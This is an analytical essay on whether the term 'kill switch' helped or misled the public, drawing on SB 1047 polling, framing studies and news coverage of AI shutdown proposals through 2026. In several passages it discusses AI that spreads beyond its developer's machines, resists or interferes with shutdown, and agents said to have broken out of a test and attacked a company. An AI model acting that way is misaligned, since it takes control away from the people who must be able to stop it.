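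He concluded that existing technical tools were unlikely to be reliable against an AI that had spread this far, so governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. His study was preliminary and deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to datacentres and dividing networks into separate parts, which he thought were probably critical to any overall strategy. A shutdown requirement could prepare these local measures, which work best while the model is still on machines that its developer can find.

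## Did the phrase help or mislead the public?

The phrase "kill switch" probably both helped and misled the public. It gave people a short name for something most of them wanted, a way to stop a dangerous AI system, but it didn't specify which copies a developer could stop or who would decide. Nobody has measured the size of either effect. Pollsters and researchers have shown that wording strongly influences what people think of AI rules in general, notably in polls on SB 1047.

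### Opposite results on one bill

In May 2024 pollsters told 800 likely voters that a California proposal would make companies test their most powerful AI systems before release. If the tests showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as shutting down the power grid, the company would have to add reasonable safeguards. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) found that 77 per cent supported the proposal. The description given to voters included no argument against the proposal.

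The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for oversight of AI, polled 1,000 Californians on 9 July for its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). It asked them about a bill that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Respondents read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents expected red tape, departing companies and damage to small and open-source developers. Fifty-nine per cent supported the bill and 20 per cent opposed it.

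A month later, another poll found the opposite. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports that Rosenblatt's firm, Bold Decision, surveyed 1,005 likely voters between 9 and 12 August, of whom 46 per cent opposed the bill and 28 per cent supported it. The memo does not name a client. An article that a forum user reposted as *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (sl8, 2024) attributes the poll to the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed SB 1047.

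In its question, Bold Decision told people that the bill would create a state agency to determine how companies could develop AI models, and that small start-ups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that some people thought such rules would drive investment and jobs out of California. It did not mention safety tests, catastrophic harm or any argument for the bill.

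In September the AI Policy Institute, whose earlier polls had drawn criticism, wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of regulating AI. The institute reported 62 per cent support for SB 1047 in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| Poll (2024) | Who answered | What the question described | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
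| David Binder Research, May | 800 likely voters | Tests and safeguards, no opposing argument | 77% | Not given |
| AI Policy Institute, July | 1,000 Californians | Tests and liability, arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, August | 1,005 likely voters | A new agency, fines and lost jobs, opponents' arguments only | 28% | 46% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September | 1,018 likely voters | Safety protocols, audits and a new state board, arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

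Public opinion did not shift this much within weeks. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of 4 and 5 August found 65 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against, and Bold Decision began its interviews four days later. Li's Fortune article came out in between, but one opinion piece could hardly have halved the bill's support.

More likely, few people knew the bill, so they judged it by the pollster's description. Even after reading both sides' arguments in July, 34 per cent could not say whether Newsom should sign it. Someone could, without contradiction, want tests for AI that might help build a biological weapon and dislike bureaucrats fining small firms, and so support the bill in one poll and oppose it in the other.

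Bold Decision's wording was the less accurate of the two. The bill provided for a new state body at the time, but the bill's main duties fell on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few small start-ups could afford. The question just before it also told people that AI could bring up to 11 million new jobs to California in five years, when the state had about 18 million jobs in total. Still, this was a real survey with a loaded question rather than a "push poll", which is a campaign call disguised as a survey, usually made to far more than 1,000 people.

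The AI Policy Institute had an interest too, and it used its August results to attack the changes that Anthropic wanted in the bill. The September poll is the best evidence because Ball, a sceptic, helped to write it. His involvement may have mattered, as the share of respondents who agreed more with the opponents' arguments than with the supporters' rose from 16 per cent in July to 28 per cent. But most respondents still sided with the bill.

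None of these four questions mentioned a shutdown, but the July survey asked about the clause separately. Its question described a requirement that models have "emergency shutdown capabilities" so that developers could disable copies in their possession (the questionnaire has "position", presumably a typing error). 73 per cent of respondents supported the requirement, 6 per cent opposed it and 20 per cent were unsure. The question included no argument against the clause and did not use the phrase "kill switch". It was a fairer summary of the text than most newspapers gave, because it limited the duty to copies the developer held.

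### Off switches in 2026

Two years later, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely US voters whether there should be "a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems". 86 per cent agreed and 6 per cent disagreed, with little difference between the parties (*AI Toplines*, 2026).

That is a very large majority, but the question gave people no reason to say no. In the same survey, support for policies such as government safety testing and export controls was between 55 and 70 per cent on six questions that included critics' arguments. Agreement was between 82 and 86 per cent on three statements without such arguments, including the one about the off switch. The policies differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but people also tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable.

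The survey shows a wording effect more clearly in its question about banning a local data centre. Support for the ban was 57 per cent when the alternative was a data centre built under no AI-specific rules, but 38 per cent for the identically worded ban when the alternative was one with required safeguards (AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). The survey offered no alternative to the off switch, such as an older model kept in reserve, and mentioned no drawback, such as a hospital losing its software.

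The interviews ended on 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. A poll taken a week later might have found more people worried about who would control the switch.

Later polls covered human control of AI and the pace of its development. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) described an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, in which about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found a similar preference for slowing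 over stopping.

So most people want to be able to stop AI systems, but far fewer want to stop developing them now. These views are consistent, but the 86 per cent figure doesn't show majority support for an actual shutdown or a conditional halt.

### What experiments on framing have tested

Framing means describing an issue in words that emphasize some of its features and leave out others. Researchers have tested several ways of framing AI, and some change what people want from government, but none of the studies below tests the phrase "kill switch".

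*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment inside a nationally representative survey. People who read a text presenting AI as social progress supported it more than people who read one presenting it as Pandora's box. The researchers also varied the pictures, showing virtual assistants, personal robots, menacing AIs from films, or no picture, but this made no difference. That is a small reason to doubt that references to Terminator had much effect on their own, although the study was done before ChatGPT, when fewer people had used such systems.

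*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages about AI's effect on the environment among 2,142 Americans. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and negative ones raised it. Like the 2021 experiment, this one compared good news with bad news, but "kill switch" is harder to classify. The phrase suggests both a danger and a remedy, so it might make a reader more worried or less.

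A vivid phrase may influence politicians as much as it influences other people. Schiff and Schiff (2024) presented AI to American state legislators in different ways and found that narratives persuaded them as much as expert information did (*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*).

Other research covers neighbouring ground:

- *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors that Americans used for AI over a year, and sorted them into 20 main types such as "tool" and "thief". This shows how people picture AI, but not what a metaphor does to their views on a law.
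- FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research with 8,255 people on ways of explaining AI's social effects, with metaphors among the candidates.
- *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) sets out an experiment on human-like descriptions of AI systems, with an extra group reading articles about large-scale disasters.
- In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents choose between pairs of proposed rules that differ in their purpose, in whether government or technology firms write them, and in whether they apply nationally or internationally.

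The last design could easily be adapted. Researchers could show randomly assigned groups the same clause under the name "kill switch", "emergency shutdown" or "duty to be able to stop the copies a company controls", then ask whether people supported it. A difference in support would show that the phrase persuades. To learn whether it also misleads, researchers would need to ask what people thought the clause did, for instance whether the company could stop a copy that a stranger had downloaded, and whether the governor could order a shutdown.

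### Three accounts of one clause

Without such an experiment, the best evidence is what journalists wrote. Fortune published two descriptions of the shutdown clause in SB 1047 in August 2024. On 26 August, *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) used the bill's term, "full shutdown", and explained it as a way to pull the plug on a potentially unsafe model "in dire circumstances". On 28 August, *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'* (Ghaffary, 2024), a Bloomberg report, described a kill switch that could turn off the companies' technology "at any time".

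A reader of Ghaffary's sentence would probably conclude that a company had to be able to shut down every copy of its model, including those other people had downloaded. "At any time" was correct in that the developer needed the capability from before training onwards, but it could also suggest that somebody might turn the technology off on a whim. Li had used the same three words in her attack on the bill three weeks earlier, and a programmer who built on open-weight models could have read Ghaffary's sentence as confirming Li's fears.

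Brice's readers would picture a last resort, which is closer to the spirit of the clause, but the bill did not limit shutdowns to dire circumstances and left each developer to write its own conditions for them. Brice also presented the shutdown capability as part of the response to risks found in testing, though a developer had to have it before there was anything to test. She gave the maximum fine for a first violation as $50,000, but that figure applied to operators of computing clusters, and a developer could have faced a penalty of millions. Someone relying on this article might have thought the clause was less strict than it was.

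The most accurate of the three accounts came two years later, in September 2026, when the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom creates panel on AI safety regulation, suggests possible 'kill switch'* said the bill would have required firms to be able to turn off the models "they directly control" if things went awry. A reader could work out from this that downloaded copies were exempt and that the firms themselves would do the switching. The newspaper had used the same words when Newsom vetoed the bill. Those three words take up little room, so lack of space does not explain why other reports left the limit out.

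Even in this article, the accurate sentence came near the end. Readers who stopped earlier, at the statement that Newsom had vetoed a bill that "would have mandated a kill switch", would have learned nothing about control.

The Korea Times had a similar gap between headline and text. Its headline, *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'*, suggested that California was building one, but the article explained that Newsom had only asked agencies whether a mandatory one was feasible. The article defined a kill switch as a way of stopping an AI system that "is deemed to have malfunctioned" or to have run out of control. This is a good, plain definition, but it leaves out who makes that judgment, which was the subject of most of the argument over the 2026 bills.

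### The case that it helped

Defenders of the phrase can point out that it made a technical duty understandable. The legislature needed several attempts to get SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown right, but people could understand from "kill switch" that somebody should be able to turn an AI system off.

Polling partly supports this. In the July 2024 survey, people found the shutdown requirement easier to judge than several other parts of the bill, with 20 per cent unsure about it, compared with 34 per cent for a new state division and 35 per cent for a public cloud computing platform. But they were responding to a plain sentence about emergency shutdowns, not to the phrase "kill switch". The idea seems easy to grasp under almost any name, so the phrase deserves less credit for clarity than its defenders might claim. It was more useful as a memorable label that fitted in a headline. Politicians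 were still using it in 2026, long after most of SB 1047's other provisions had dropped out of the news.

Defenders could also argue that the phrase named a minimum that both parties could support, and there is strong evidence of broad agreement on the idea. In the July 2024 survey, 71 per cent of Democrats and 44 per cent of Republicans supported SB 1047 as a whole, a gap of 27 points. For the shutdown requirement, the figures were 79 and 70 per cent, a gap of 9 points (AI Policy Institute, 2024). This was the smallest gap for any of the eight provisions; the next smallest was 16 points. Small party samples make the exact numbers uncertain, but the shutdown clause was clearly among the least partisan parts of the bill.

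Members of Congress showed the same pattern in 2026. A Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act together, and another Republican proposed an emergency button, but they disagreed about whether officials or companies should decide. The shared phrase may have given them a common starting point, but it also made them look closer to agreement than they were. Montana's unanimous vote to restrict kill switches on personal property suggests that support for a kill switch depends heavily on whose property it can switch off.

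The best argument for the phrase may be that it put human control at the centre of the debate. Many AI proposals concern audits, reports and thresholds, which can sound like paperwork, whereas a switch implies that a person stays in charge. Lieu used it in that way when he introduced his bill, saying, according to Reason, "We are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions." In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 Americans said they wanted the government to keep AI under human control, so the phrase matched a widespread concern. It probably did not create that concern, which by then had much stronger causes, including the attack on Hugging Face.

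The phrase fits only part of what worries people. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents. A shutdown capability helps against both, since a company can also cut off criminals' access. But journalists usually explained the switch as a remedy for AI that had gone "rogue", which tied it to the less common fear.

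### The case that it misled

Critics have a longer list of complaints, and the record supports some of them much better than others.

The easiest fault to confirm in the phrase is that it suggests a single button, since shutting down a hosted model means stopping many copies on many machines. The phrase did harm when some opponents of SB 1047 took it literally, because it drew part of the dispute over open-weight models towards a mechanism nobody had proposed. Brookings found that misrepresentations of the bill's text had influenced its final amendment, though it did not single out the kill switch. Confusion over the shutdown clause did lead lawmakers to make its final wording clearer.

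The phrase also made shutdown sound more reliable than it can be. People expect a switch to work every time, and in 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked explicitly about a "guaranteed" one. No developer can guarantee to stop copies that other people have downloaded or stolen. Both opponents and supporters of the bill overstated what was possible. Supporters who cite the 86 per cent are citing support for something that no law could deliver for open-weight models. A smaller majority, 73 per cent, backed the achievable measure in the AI Policy Institute's 2024 question, which was about copies in the developer's possession.

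It is harder to judge whether the phrase suggested state control. It had done so in 2010, and Reason made the same connection in 2026 when it compared the Lieu-Moran bill with the "internet kill switch". In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warned that any talk in government of a mandated kill switch for information technology "should raise the hairs on the back of our heads".

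The idea that the government could use the switch is a fair reading of the Lieu-Moran bill but not of SB 1047 or the Seoul promise, which left the decision to companies. The word "mandated" hides this difference, since a government can require a switch without being allowed to use it. No pollster asked Californians who they thought would use the switch. Opponents could also raise the fear of state control without the phrase. Bold Decision's question about "state bureaucrats" never mentioned a switch, yet more people opposed SB 1047 than supported it.

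People might not have been pleased to learn that the company would control the switch. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Anyone who thought a public official would control the switch could have supported SB 1047 for a power it did not grant.

### Prevention and false reassurance

Another complaint is that the phrase shifted attention from prevention to reaction. The Seoul headlines are the clearest example, since the promise they reported was mainly preventive. Ghaffary also used the kill switch as her example of the precautions SB 1047 required, before mentioning third-party testing.

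There is little sign that the public made the same shift. In July 2024, support was almost equal for safety measures in general (74 per cent) and the shutdown requirement (73 per cent). In 2026, AI Policy Institute respondents preferred compulsory safety review before release to voluntary review by 65 per cent to 22, and 86 per cent of Quinnipiac respondents wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed. These polls asked about each measure separately, so they cannot show what people would give up if they had to choose, but they suggest that the public was still interested in prevention.

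Lawmakers' actions only partly support the complaint. In SB 53, California kept the duty to publish a safety framework and dropped the shutdown provision, the opposite of what the complaint predicts. But the AI Kill Switch Act would require a shutdown capability without any testing before release. Lieu was drafting a separate bill on testing, so he had not ignored prevention, but the kill switch bill came first and got the headlines.

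The most serious criticism is false reassurance. Thierer told Reason that a federal mandate could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and then stop competing on safety. He was talking about the Lieu-Moran bill, but the same objection applies to SB 1047's clause, because a developer could have satisfied it on paper with a list of machines and a procedure that nobody had practised.

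Thierer's argument is about minimum standards, though, and would apply equally to a rule with a plainer name. It also depends on companies competing on safety when no law requires it. Some do, but several Seoul signatories missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework, and Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause. A weak minimum may still be better than none for companies that would otherwise do less. A standard that tests whether the shutdown works, with drills and outside checks, would answer his worry.

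Thierer compared a kill switch mandate with American drone rules, under which companies spent years seeking approvals while China came to dominate the market. But requiring developers to be able to shut down a model does not make them seek permission to release it, so it would cause much less delay than the drone approvals did.

People who fear a catastrophe have reason to worry that the phrase gives false reassurance. If the public believes that a switch exists, it may accept the development of systems that nobody could reliably switch off. Companies asked whether a system should be built could then reply that it could be stopped later. The danger would be greatest for a system able to copy itself elsewhere or interfere with its own shutdown, because a switch would then be most needed and least reliable.

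Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar started from this problem in September 2026. Their proposal, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, would ban "superintelligent" AI, which it describes as able to surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down, and would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules. Most kill switch proposals assume that somebody can build a dependable switch, whereas Sanders and Casar would prohibit systems on which it might fail. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, surveyed more than 1,300 likely voters and found that 68 per cent supported the plan and 25 per cent opposed it. Among Republicans, 63 per cent supported it.

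There is little polling evidence that talk of kill switches has made Americans complacent about AI. Most of the AI Policy Institute's respondents who wanted an off switch in June 2026 also thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they could control it, a view shared by 82 per cent of the whole sample. By the autumn, 64 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, and 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's were concerned that future systems could threaten human survival. People might have been even more worried without the phrase, but it is unlikely to have reassured them much after a summer in which AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company.
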